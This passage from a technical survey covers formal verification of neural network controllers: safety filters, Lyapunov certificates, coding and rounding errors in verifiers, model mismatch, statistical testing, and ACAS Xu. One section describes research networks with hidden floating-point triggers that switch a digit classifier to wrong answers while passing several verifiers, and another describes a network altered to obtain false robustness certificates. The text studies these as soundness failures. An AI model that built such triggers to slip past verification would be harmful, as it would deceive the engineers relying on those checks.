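A filter that intervenes changes the closed loop, so stability proofs, gain proofs and test results for the network alone no longer apply. A robot whose goal lies directly behind an obstacle may stop in front of the obstacle, because the network keeps outputting a command to move ahead and the safe action closest to that command is to stand still. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) concerns resting points of this kind, which attract nearby trajectories. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) also refers to work on filters that cause endless cycles or unbounded trajectories.

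Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a safety filter need not reduce performance. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can be kept safe forever. It blocks every unsafe action and no safe one, so a network trained with it can still learn every safe behaviour. They prove that the best network under such a filter earns as much reward as the best safe controller. In simulated navigation tasks, training with the filter caused no safety violations, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered networks.

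The theorem applies to the best possible network, which training may not produce, and it requires the same filter in training and in use. Oh and colleagues note earlier reports of networks that do not account for their filter and keep outputting unsafe actions, which makes the plant oscillate. The theorem also requires a perfect filter. If the unsafe states of the two-neuron plant begin beyond 1.2, a perfect filter permits every state up to 1. The filter for |x| ≤ 0.9 is stricter, so it would reduce the reward on a task that earns the most at 0.95, however long the network trained.

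## Errors in the proof, in the checking code and in the program that runs

The guarantees for networks, envelopes and filters all depend on inequalities that a program has checked. That program may skip some states or contain a mistake, and the deployed controller may compute slightly different actions from the controller in the proof.

### States near the target

Close to the target, a Lyapunov function and its decrease are both tiny. With V(x) = x² in the two-neuron loop, a step from x = 10⁻⁶ lowers V by less than 10⁻¹², and rounding errors in the verifier can hide a difference that small. Many continuous-time checks therefore skip a small region around the target. *Neural Lyapunov Control* excludes a small ball for this reason and argues that deviations inside it are physically insignificant.

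The exclusion weakens the theorem, because a controller can now pass the check even if it works badly inside the ball. Suppose the two-neuron controller outputs 0 whenever |x| < 0.05. V still falls at every state outside that interval. Inside the interval, the state grows by 10% per step until it leaves, and then the controller pushes it back in. The state never settles, though it stays within 0.055 of the target.

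In discrete time, a single step could also carry the state from the ball to somewhere outside the proved region. The two-neuron actuator is too weak to do this, since even the worst command, +1 at x = 0.05, moves the state only to x = 0.155. For other plants, a similar limit has to be proved. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, by Wu and colleagues, requires V to fall by at least a fixed amount ζ per step outside the ball, so the state reaches the ball within about V(x₀)/ζ steps. Limits on the steepness of the plant, the controller and V then bound how far one step can carry the state back out, if the controller's output at the target is nearly right. If the ball is small enough, the state ends up in a somewhat larger region around the target and stays there.

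Proving convergence to the target itself requires a separate argument for the skipped region. In the two-neuron loop, the next state is exactly 0.8x for |x| up to 1/3, which completes the proof. For a smooth plant, engineers can use a linear approximation with a proved bound on its error.

### Numerical tolerances

The tolerance in dReal does not weaken a proof, because it can cause false alarms but cannot hide a violation.

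A tolerance in the Lyapunov condition has the opposite effect. Some discrete-time checks accept a state if

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + δ

for a small positive δ. V then falls only to about δ/κ. With V(x) = x², κ = 0.02 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the state ends up within about 0.007 of the target, which is usually good enough. Without κ the condition proves very little, because V may rise by 10⁻⁶ at every step. Starting from 0.5, it could pass a threshold of 0.81 after 310,000 steps, or 52 minutes at 100 steps per second.

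Semidefinite solvers return matrices that satisfy an inequality only up to rounding error. Chang and colleagues describe this numerical sensitivity as a well-known obstacle to fully satisfying the Lyapunov conditions. The remedy is to require the inequality to hold with a small margin and then check the solver's answer in exact fractions. For the two-neuron matrix M with r = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the first diagonal entry is −37/300 and the determinant is 319/162,000. The calculation involves no rounding, so the negative first entry and positive determinant prove that M is negative definite.

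### Steps over the edge of the box

Many proofs use the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the checked box. In continuous time, a trajectory that starts in this set can't leave the box, because it would have to cross the edge, where V is too high. In discrete time, a trajectory can jump over the edge to a point where V is lower, because a neural V can also be low outside the box. Nobody has checked the condition there, so V may then rise again.

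Wu and colleagues therefore choose a lower threshold. They compute how far outside the box one step can reach, then take the minimum of V over all states between the edge of the box and that distance. If V starts below this minimum, the next state cannot lie in that outer zone, so it is still in the box. The check that Yang and colleagues use with α,β-CROWN avoids the problem by requiring the next state to lie in the box.

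### A coding error that skipped nearly half the box

Mistakes in the code that sets up a check are harder to notice than a stated tolerance. Wu and colleagues reported the first automated stability proof for a model of a vertical take-off aircraft with six state variables. Their box allowed each variable to range from −1 to 1, and they meant to exclude only the cube around the target where all six variables are below 0.1 in absolute value. That cube is one millionth (0.1⁶) of the box's volume.

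To exclude only the region where all six variables are within 0.1 of zero, a program should check every state where the largest of the six absolute values is at least 0.1. The code used the smallest absolute value instead, so it skipped every state where any one variable was within 0.1 of zero. It therefore checked only 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, of the box. The unchecked 47 per cent includes every state in which the aircraft is nearly level, however fast it is moving. Any trajectory that converges to the target has to enter this unchecked part.

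Yang and colleagues found the error when they re-verified the trained models with α,β-CROWN. They could reproduce the published results with the code released on 10 December 2023. Wu and colleagues corrected the region in a version released on 29 December, but Yang and colleagues found that training failed with the corrected region. The paper's theorem still holds, but the claim that the aircraft's controller met the theorem's conditions does not. Shi and colleagues later used certified training to produce a controller for a six-variable vertical take-off aircraft, and they fully verified it.

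A different solver would not have revealed the mistake. To compare speeds fairly, Yang and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN the same incomplete region, and it finished in 217 seconds, compared with 1,935 for the original verifier. Both results were correct for the states they covered. A simple test of coverage would have been more useful. Drawing ten random states from the box and looking up whether the program had checked each one would have had about a 0.2 per cent chance of missing the gap.

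Yang and colleagues also mention reports of errors and reproducibility problems in the code for *Neural Lyapunov Control*, but do not describe them.

### Errors inside the solver

A mixed-integer program can leave out states in a less visible way. Its constraints for each ReLU use limits ℓ and m on the neuron's input. If a state produces an input outside these limits, the constraints have no solution for that state, so the solver excludes it. In the two-neuron loop on |x| ≤ 0.9, the input to the first neuron, 1 − 3x, ranges from −1.7 to 3.7. If a programmer entered limits of −1 and 3, the solver would cover only |x| ≤ 2/3 and report a largest next state of 0.63 instead of 0.89. Wu and colleagues warn that arbitrary limits make verification unsound, and compute theirs with interval arithmetic.

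Even a correctly stated problem can get a wrong answer, because most optimisation solvers use rounded arithmetic. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that fooled a complete verifier by triggering numerical errors in its mixed-integer solver. A complete verifier is supposed to prove every true property if it has enough time. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity ran that network through several verifiers. It misled three of them, all of which use optimisation in some form, but not the tools that rely on carefully rounded bound propagation.

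### The same network in different arithmetic

A bound-propagation tool can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its result contains the network's exact output over the real numbers. This solves only part of the problem, because the deployed network computes in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds after each operation. Its output can therefore differ from the exact one.

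Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the precision and on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. In 64-bit arithmetic the same sum gives 1. Subtracting first, as in 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, gives 1 in 32-bit arithmetic too. On graphics processors and in software libraries, additions are ordered for speed, and the order can change from one run to the next.

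Szász and colleagues built hidden triggers from sums whose results depend on the precision or order of the arithmetic. They added neurons that compute these sums to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and a changed result switched the network to wrong answers. Its accuracy was 98.11 per cent in normal operation and 0.11 per cent when the trigger was active. They tested the triggers that depend on order in eight settings, combining two software libraries, a processor or graphics card, and batches of one or ten images. They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images.

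| Trigger | Settings that activated it | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 32-bit or 64-bit, as designed | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

On one graphics card and library, the network with the easy trigger failed when it received images one at a time but worked normally in batches of ten. All three configurations of β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, were among those that missed the harder trigger. Szász and colleagues prove that bound propagation is sound for the deployed program if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the program. If the order is unknown or varies, a verifier would need to find the order that gives the most extreme result, which they suspect is NP-hard.

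These networks show that a proof over the real numbers cannot rule out sabotage by a supplier who knows the deployment hardware. They were built as attacks on image classifiers, so they are not evidence that rounding is a danger in ordinary controllers. For a network trained in good faith, the practical question is whether the rounding error is smaller than the margin in the proof for the control loop.

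### How much error a loop tolerates

As with the copied controllers above, the interval |x| ≤ 0.9 in the two-neuron loop stays forward invariant if the command is never off by more than 0.1. All errors together can therefore move the next state by up to 0.01 at each step without breaking this invariance.

Rounding in 32-bit floating point changes the output of such a small network by less than 10⁻⁶, far below the limit. Cheaper chips often use fixed-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits after the point. If the program truncates the command to four such digits, the error stays below 0.0625 and the proof still holds. With three digits, the error can approach 0.125, which is too large for the proof to hold. The loop might still be safe, since the command −1 needs no rounding, but showing that would require a new proof.

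The tolerance shrinks as the proved region grows, and it is zero for the closed interval from −1 to 1. That interval is forward invariant over the real numbers, but a single command of −0.999999 at x = 1 moves the state to 1.0000001. The state then passes 1.2 after about 150 more steps, even if every later command is exactly −1.

### Rounding as a game

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend VerSAILLE, the method that proves a network stays inside a control envelope, to cover such errors. They describe the loop as a game between two players, whose names come from the logic they use. Demon picks an action from the envelope, and Angel then changes it by any amount up to δ and also controls the environment. Angel can distort the sensor readings beforehand as well. The envelope is robust if Demon can always keep the system safe. For errors in the action,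 it is enough that

for every state in the invariant, some action u exists such that u + e is in the envelope for every |e| ≤ δ.

The two-neuron envelope for |x| ≤ 1 fails this test for every positive δ. At x = 1 the envelope contains only the command −1, so Angel wins by weakening that command slightly. The envelope for |x| ≤ 0.9 passes for δ up to 0.1, because at x = 0.9 Demon can choose −1, and any command up to −0.9 is still safe there.

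Tightening a threshold does not always help. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can only move toward a wall or stand still. Even when it is told to stop, an error in its speed can move it forward a little at each step, so it eventually hits the wall no matter how early it brakes. If the robot can also reverse, the envelope can be made robust.

Teuber and colleagues found that an existing envelope for adaptive cruise control was not robust either. It allowed any state from which full braking would avoid a crash, however narrowly. The car in the earlier example, which closes at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, needs a gap of 10 metres. If it had that gap but braked at only 4.9, it would need 10.2 metres to stop closing and would hit the car ahead. One repair is to calculate the required gap from weaker braking. If the braking may fall short by 1 metre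 per second squared, the car needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres. Teuber and colleagues revised their envelope to allow for inexact braking and proved the new version both safe and robust.

A robust envelope guarantees only that a suitable action exists, so a second check has to show that the network's own action stays in the envelope under every error up to δ. The program Daisy then generates fixed-point code and proves that the code's output differs from the exact network's by at most δ. The table gives the time each stage takes and the code's running time, in clock cycles, on a programmable chip.

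| Network | Proof without errors | Proof with errors | Code generation | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 567 cycles |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 579 cycles |
| Aircraft advice after "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h | 655 cycles |
| Aircraft advice after "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h | 656 cycles |

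At 100 million cycles per second, even the slowest of these takes under 7 microseconds. When a network chooses among a few actions, even a tiny error near the border between two of them can switch the choice, so the proof has to show that both actions are safe there.

A larger tolerance can make the code faster. For the robot, Teuber and colleagues used a simple formula as the controller. A 32-bit version had an error of at most 0.0000054 and took 68 cycles. Since the proof allowed an error of 0.25, Daisy could shorten the numbers to at most 17 bits, which cut the time to 30 cycles. The first cruise control network did not get faster, because it still needed 31 or 32 bits to guarantee an error of at most 1.0, which is the whole tolerance in its safety proof. If rounding errors could actually reach 1.0, no tolerance would be left for inaccurate brakes, so engineers have to divide it between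 the two.

### Changes after the proof

A proof covers one set of weights. Engineers often change the weights afterwards, for example by storing them with fewer bits (quantisation), deleting small ones to save memory, or training the network further on new data. The proof then no longer applies to the controller that runs, even if tests show almost no difference between it and the original.

Suppose a compressed copy of the two-neuron network stores its output bias as −0.8 instead of −1, which makes its output 0.2 too high at every state. Near the target, the next state becomes 0.8x + 0.02, so the loop settles at 0.1 instead of zero. When x is above 1/3, the next state becomes 1.1x − 0.08, so every start above 0.8 diverges. The original proof covered starts up to 0.9, but only for the uncompressed network.

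Engineers can restore the guarantee in two ways. The first is to bound the difference between the old and new networks over the whole region and compare it with the tolerance in the original proof. Here the difference is 0.2 and the tolerance is 0.1, so the new network fails this check. The second way is to verify the new network directly. Teuber and colleagues note that verification is PSPACE-hard for quantised networks with exact machine arithmetic, which probably makes it harder than NP-complete problems.

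Further training carries the same risk, even when its objective is to make the proof succeed. Shi and colleagues observe that, during certified training, later updates can introduce new counterexamples in boxes that an earlier version had passed. When training has some other goal, such as lower fuel use, the objective does not reward preserving the certificate.

How much has to be verified again after the controller changes depends on the method. A Lyapunov or barrier function may still be valid for the new controller, but the verifier has to check the whole region again. A control envelope requires only a new check of the network, and a safety filter requires no new check as long as the filter and its arithmetic stay the same.

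### Checking the checker

A verifier is a large program, and a user who sees only the word "proved" has to trust all of it. A proof-producing verifier also outputs the reasons for its answer, and a much smaller program can check them. For linear constraints, the reasons can be a list of multipliers. Suppose the claim is that no state between 0.45 and 0.9 in the two-neuron loop moves to 0.9 or above. The known facts are x ≤ 0.9 and u = −1. Multiplying the first by 1.1 and the second by 0.1, then adding them, gives

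1.1x + 0.1u ≤ 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89.

The checker only has to do some exact arithmetic with the two multipliers, no matter how long the verifier took to find them. After branch-and-bound, the proof contains a list of multipliers for each piece, and the checker also confirms that the pieces cover the whole box. These checks guard against mistakes in the solver's search and rounding. They would not have caught the error in the aircraft code if the checker had received the same wrong description of the region.

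Another option is to prove the verifier correct with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Tobler and colleagues verified a certifier for image classifiers this way, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines it. The certifier declares an image robust if the score of the winning class exceeds every other score by more than Lε, where ε is the largest allowed change to the image and L limits how fast the difference between two scores can change. The certifier computes in exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own.

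Murray nevertheless found false certificates, because the proof assumes that the network also computes exactly. For normally trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, these occurred only for input changes of about 10⁻⁶ or less, and a search at the usual values of ε found none. Murray then altered a digit-recognition network by adding a million to each neuron in its last hidden layer and cancelling this in the next layer. This has almost no effect in exact arithmetic, but in floating point the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The altered network kept an accuracy of 98.33 per cent, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For at least 24 of these, a change to the image within the certified limit changed the network's answer. On a harder set of colour images, the same method produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9 per cent of those issued.

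Increasing L would not solve this, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's certifier keeps the exact network's L and adds a bound on the rounding error for every input within ε. The difference in scores must exceed the largest change that L allows within ε plus the rounding bound. The certifier rejects every certificate that the searches had refuted, takes milliseconds per image and approves nearly as many images as before on all but one of the models. On five image models, it was more than ten times as fast as ERAN, an existing tool that also accounts for floating point.

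Murray used generative AI to develop the formal proof and audited its definitions, assumptions and main theorems. The proof assistant checks the remaining steps regardless of who or what wrote them. However, Murray ran the experiments with a separate Python implementation that has no such proof, so a coding error there could still produce a false certificate.

The method is for classifiers, but a control proof also needs a bound on rounding error. If such a bound guaranteed that the two-neuron program's command stays within 0.1 of the exact command, the interval |x| ≤ 0.9 would remain forward invariant for the deployed controller. Murray's theory covers ReLU networks but not tanh or sigmoid networks, because computing those functions adds rounding errors that the current bounds do not include.

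## Differences between the model and the physical system

Every guarantee described so far is about a set of equations, and it applies to the machine only if the machine behaves in a way those equations allow. Engineers can calculate the largest rounding error from the controller's code, but they have no similar way to calculate how closely the plant's equations match the machine.

### An actuator weaker than the model assumes

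The model of the two-neuron plant is x⁺ = 1.1x + bu, with an actuator strength b of 0.1. In the proof for |x| ≤ 0.9, a state at 0.9 moves to 0.89. If the real actuator is 15 per cent weaker, b is 0.085, and the same state moves to 0.99 − 0.085 = 0.905, then to 0.9105, and passes 1.2 after 21 steps. The controller already sends its strongest command, so no other network could do better from that start.

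A robust proof covers every plant in a given range. If b can lie anywhere from 0.085 to 0.1, the proof has to hold for the weakest actuator, b = 0.085. That actuator can keep a positive state x from growing only if 1.1x − 0.085 ≤ x, so the guaranteed set is |x| ≤ 0.85.

This robustness shrinks the region that the proof covers. Even if the actuator has its full strength, and every start below 1 therefore converges, the robust proof covers only starts below 0.85. Each further uncertainty shrinks the region again. If the growth factor may be as high as 1.12 instead of 1.1, and a disturbance may add up to 0.02 per step, the limit becomes (0.085 − 0.02)/0.12, or about 0.54. The loss compounds with the number of state variables, because a region that is 15 per cent shorter in each of twelve directions has only 14 per cent of the original volume. Designers therefore have to choose a range of uncertainty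 wide enough to include the real machine but narrow enough to leave a useful region. The robust gain proofs of Junnarkar and colleagues, for example, allowed for torque errors of up to 25 per cent.

### Other common differences

The next table changes one thing at a time in the two-neuron loop and keeps the rest of the model exact.

| Difference | Change in the loop | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | The state grows by 12% per step, not 10% | Starts above 0.83 diverge |
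| Unmodelled dynamics | The actuator moves only halfway to each new command per step | From 0.9, the state rises to 0.97 before it falls |
| Delay | Commands take effect five steps late | Small oscillations around the target grow |
| Sensor error | Readings are always 0.1 too high | The state settles at −0.15 |
| Larger disturbance | A constant push of 0.03, where the proof allowed 0.02 | Starts above 0.7 diverge, though the proof covers 0.8 |

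The size of an error poorly predicts the harm it does. An error of less than 2 per cent in the growth factor removes more of the region than an actuator that is 15 per cent too weak. The interval |x| ≤ 0.9 stays forward invariant even when the sensor is wrong by as much as 0.6, because at x = 0.9 a reading of 0.3 still produces the command −0.9, which is just enough to hold the state.

Discrete-time proofs also do not cover the motion between samples. In a linear plant with one state variable, the state moves in one direction while the command is constant, so it stays between consecutive sampled values. But a plant with several state variables can cross a safety limit and return before the next sample.

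### Worst-case errors in the estimated state

Many controllers receive an estimate of the state x instead of x itself. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) verify a fixed controller that receives x + e, where the error e can take any value within a known bound. Their method treats the error as an opponent that always picks the worst value.

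The method needs a function l(x) that is positive at permitted states and zero or negative at failures. The value V of a starting state is the lowest l that the opponent can force within a time limit T. If V is positive, no sequence of errors within the bound causes a failure before T. In the two-neuron loop without errors, with l(x) = 1.2 − |x|, a start at 1.01 has a value of 0.13 over 20 steps and −0.25 over 40 steps.

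A program computes V on a grid of states, working backward from the time limit. At each grid point it looks for the error that makes V fall fastest, which is the one that minimises

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x + e)).

Here f gives the plant's rate of change. If the controller is a simple formula, the program can find this error exactly. For a neural controller, α,β-CROWN first bounds the commands the network could output under the permitted errors, and the program then takes the worst command within those bounds. The bounds may include commands the network would never output, so the analysis can raise false alarms. A strict proof would also need a bound on the numerical error of the grid.

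In the first case study, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. A network estimates its sideways position and heading from a wing-mounted camera, and a short formula computes the steering command. Lin and colleagues ran the network on test images from a flight simulator and set the error bounds to contain a chosen share of the errors they observed. For an aircraft that starts on the centreline pointing straight ahead, they proved safety with bounds that contain up to 99.68 per cent of these errors. The proof fails at 99.7 per cent, but it succeeds at that level with other settings of the steering formula.

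Errors outside the bounds are rare, but each run includes many images. If the camera took ten images per second and the errors were independent, about 47 per cent of 20-second runs would include at least one error beyond the 99.68 per cent bound, and the proof doesn't cover those runs. Most of them might still be safe, because the analysis assumes the worst permitted error at every moment.

The second case study is a simulated rover that drives among obstacles in the dark at 1 metre per second. Its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second in each direction until it switches on its headlights. Lin and colleagues compared a predictive controller with a neural network trained to imitate it. The network had a larger set of states from which they could not rule out a collision, partly because it copied the predictive controller imperfectly and partly because the computed bounds on its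 output were loose.

Tests of the predictive controller with 10,000 random trajectories from each grid state missed many unsafe states that the worst-case analysis found. More trials would probably not have helped, since the estimates had already settled after a tenth of the samples. A collision may require a long series of errors in the same direction, and random errors tend to cancel out.

Lin and colleagues used the results to decide when the rover needs light. For each state, they computed how long the rover can drive in the dark before some sequence of errors could make a collision unavoidable. The neural controller has to switch on its lights slightly earlier than the expert.

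### Taxiing with a camera in the loop

The taxiing analysis above replaces the camera and its network with error bounds. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues instead include the camera images in their analysis. Since no equation gives the image a camera will record, they use a second network trained to generate runway images. It takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for variation in the surroundings, and outputs a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. Joining it to the controller produces one network with four inputs.

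They divide the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells and compute from which cells the aircraft stays on the runway.

| How often the controller acts | Cells classed as safe |
|---|---|
| Once per second | 90% |
| Twice per second | 89% |
| 10 times per second | 76% |
| 100 times per second | 0% |
| Continuously | 84% |

The zero arises because the overestimates from 100 steps per second add up to too much for a proof. It does not show that a fast controller is dangerous. The continuous analysis avoids this accumulation, but it applies to a controller that no computer can run exactly. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out that real systems usually act at a nearly fixed rate, and they leave the effect of the slight fluctuations to future work.

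The continuous result also depends on the error margins of the local linear models that replace the network. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, to check whether each cell's margin was wide enough. For about 80 per cent of the cells, neither verifier could prove or refute this, even with a 12-hour time limit for α,β-CROWN. Most of the remaining margins were correct, but a few were too narrow by about 5 per cent. Widening all margins by a tenth lowered the share of safe cells only from 84 to 83 per cent. The verifiers still left most margins undecided, so the 83 per cent figure is an estimate that is only partly proved.

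These queries are hard partly because they compare the network's output with a line that depends on its input, while the verifiers were built for conditions on the output alone. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) adopted them as a set of test problems, adding connections to carry the inputs through to the output. They were still in use two years later, when Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, described a new file format that can express linear constraints directly, which makes such queries easier to write but not necessarily easier to prove.

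Even a complete proof would cover only images that the generator can produce. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched a flight simulator for conditions in which an experimental taxiing network from Boeing would fail. They found some in which the aircraft left the runway, and retraining the network on the results removed several of the failures. A generator that represents the surroundings with two numbers may be unable to produce images of such conditions.

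### Plants known only from data

Engineers sometimes have no equations for the plant and must estimate them from measurements. *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2018) fits one network to measurements of the plant, trains a second to control it, and computes reachable sets for the two networks together. The resulting proof is about the fitted network, so applying it to the plant would also require a bound on the fitting error.

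Engineers can find such a bound if they know the form of the equations. Suppose they know that the two-neuron plant has the form x⁺ = ax + bu but don't know a or b. They start it at x = 1 with u = 0 and measure a next state of 1.1, then start it at x = 0 with u = 1 and measure 0.1. If each measurement is wrong by at most 0.01, a lies between 1.09 and 1.11 and b between 0.09 and 0.11. The worst combination, a = 1.11 and b = 0.09, gives a guaranteed set of |x| ≤ 0.09/0.11, or about 0.82.

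*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* extends this idea to continuous-time nonlinear plants of the form ẋ = AZ(x, u). Z is a known list of functions, such as the sine of an angle, and the matrix A contains unknown coefficients. An experiment records the rates of change in a matrix X₁ and the values of the listed functions in a matrix Z₀. If D contains the measurement errors, then

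X₁ = AZ₀ + D, and therefore A = (X₁ − D)Z₀†,

where Z₀† is a right inverse of Z₀. The Lyapunov function V has to fall for every D within a known bound, described by a matrix Δ. Checking each D separately is impossible, but the inequality 2pq ≤ αp² + q²/α replaces them all with a single condition:

2∇V·X₁Z₀†Z + α|Δᵀ∇V|² + |Z₀†Z|²/α < 0.

The first term is twice the rate at which V changes in the estimated model, and the other two allow for the measurement errors. Training adjusts the positive number α along with the controller and V.

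In a pendulum example, the data consist of 50 simulated measurements with errors of up to 0.01 in the rates of change. The solver dReal proved the condition everywhere except in a small ball around the upright position, where the method relies on a linear approximation. That approximation requires a limit on how sharply the equations curve inside the ball, but the method uses the largest curvature found at sampled points, so this part is not a full proof.

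The guarantee assumes that the list Z contains every function in the true equations, that the experiment varies the state and action enough to determine all the coefficients, and that the error bound is correct. For the pendulum, Z contains the angle, its sine, the speed and the torque. It omits dry friction, which depends on the direction of motion, so no choice of coefficients would describe a pendulum that has it. The proof also allows for uncertainty only in the coefficients, not for sensor noise or disturbances while the controller is running.

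More data can make the condition harder to satisfy, because the bound on the total measurement error grows with the number of measurements. This happened in the pendulum example, although the proof still succeeded with 1,000 measurements.

### Guarantees from trials under changed conditions

Engineers can avoid a model of this kind by testing the controller in many random trials. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) do this in simulation while they train the controller. They begin with a small ellipsoid of starting states, taken from a matrix inequality for a linear controller. They train a network on these states and test it on new random scenarios. If no trial fails, they enlarge the ellipsoid and repeat. If one fails, they add that scenario to the training set, retrain and restart the test.

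Passing the test means, with 99 per cent confidence, that at most 1 per cent of scenarios end in a safety violation or a reward below a stated minimum. The standard formula requires 459 trials in a row without a failure, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. The method's main advantage is that this number does not depend on how many state variables the plant has. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, the final ellipsoid had 224 times the volume of the one from the matrix inequality, which makes it about 1.6 times as long in each direction on average. The guarantee for the smaller region comes from a proof about a linear model, while the guarantee for the larger one comes from sampled runs of limited length.

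As in the earlier test with random starts, the 1 per cent applies only to scenarios drawn in the same way. Suppose a tester draws starts evenly from |x| ≤ 0.9 in the two-neuron loop, and every run converges. If the actuator later loses 15 per cent of its strength, the 5.6 per cent of starts beyond 0.85 diverge. If the plant in use also tends to start between 0.8 and 0.9, half of its runs fail.

The bound can be adjusted for a limited change in the scenarios. If at most 2 per cent of them are of a new kind and the rest are as before, the failure rate can rise by at most 2 percentage points, even if the controller fails in every new one. This adjustment requires knowing that the share of new scenarios is at most 2 per cent.

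### Tests on hardware

Curcio and colleagues also ran their controllers on a real cart and pole and a real quadrotor, with the controllers acting 50 times per second on both. They compared the linear controller from the matrix inequality with two neural controllers, one of them trained with sensor and actuator noise. In some runs a powerful fan blew on the machine.

On the cart and pole, all three controllers kept the pole upright. When the cart started 0.2 metres off target without the fan, the network trained with noise settled in 72 steps, or 1.4 seconds, while the linear controller took the entire 20-second run. On the quadrotor, all three completed the course without the fan, and the network trained with noise followed it most closely. With the fan, both networks succeeded but the linear controller failed.

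The linear controller's certificate assumes a linear model without wind, so the controller's failure does not contradict it. The failure shows how little protection a correct proof gives once its assumptions no longer hold. The networks' guarantee did not cover the fan either, because the simulated trials did not include one. Their success with the fan is encouraging evidence of robustness, but it comes from only a few runs. It also does not test a proved neural controller, because the networks' guarantee is statistical.

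Passing the statistical test did not ensure that a controller would behave well outside the test conditions. Curcio and colleagues returned to networks from the first round of training, which had passed for the small ellipsoid. One of them could not stabilise the cart and pole. On the quadrotor, both networks failed to complete the course in a more detailed simulator, and one crashed. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large tested region is essential for a controller to work on the real machine. However, the later networks had also trained for longer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the larger region from that of the extra training.

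### What verification can settle and what takes measurement

Once engineers have specified the uncertainty, they can use a verifier to check whether the two-neuron loop stays within a set for every actuator strength from 0.085 to 0.1, every delay up to one step and every sensor error up to 0.05. A better verifier or more computing time can turn an undecided result into a proof, as it might for the taxiing margins, but neither can establish that the actuator on a particular machine has a strength of at least 0.085.

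Finding the strength b requires measurements, which also have errors. When the two-neuron controller sends −1, b = 1.1x − x⁺, where x and x⁺ are successive states. If each reading can be wrong by 0.01, the calculated b can be wrong by 0.021, which is too much to distinguish 0.085 from 0.1 in one step. Averaging over many steps narrows the range if the errors are random and independent.

Machines also change after installation. *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2025) notes that designers rarely know the disturbances in advance, and that these can invalidate a Lyapunov function that was correct for the model. It proposes monitoring the controller by fitting new Lyapunov functions to trajectories recorded in operation. A function that decreases along those trajectories does not prove stability for other states, but monitoring can warn that the old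 certificate no longer applies.

If the first sign of the weak actuator is a move from 0.9 to 0.905, no command can bring the state back. So engineers have to detect the loss of strength while the state is still below 0.85, and until they do, only the smaller set is safe to use.

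## Aircraft collision avoidance: properties of the network and safety of the loop

Even with an exact model and exact arithmetic, a correct proof gives little protection if it concerns the wrong property. Aircraft collision avoidance is the best-documented example. Since 2017, researchers have proved many properties of one set of neural networks, but have also found encounters in which the same networks steer an aircraft into danger.

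### From a table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing a successor, ACAS X. The version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, avoids other aircraft by turning. Once per second it takes in the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until the two are at similar altitudes, and its previous advisory. It then issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

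The designers used dynamic programming to compute the best advisory for each situation and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 networks to reproduce the table's scores, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft are at similar altitudes. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

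These networks were an early research prototype, built without a safety guarantee. Dynamic programming balanced collision risk against unnecessary alerts under a probabilistic model of flight, and the trained networks only approximated the result.

### Ten proved or refuted properties

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) listed ten properties that the networks should have and tried to prove them. Their solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It lets a ReLU's output temporarily differ from the value its input requires, then repairs the mismatch. It splits the neuron into active and inactive cases only after several repairs have failed, and it often needed to split only about a tenth of the neurons.

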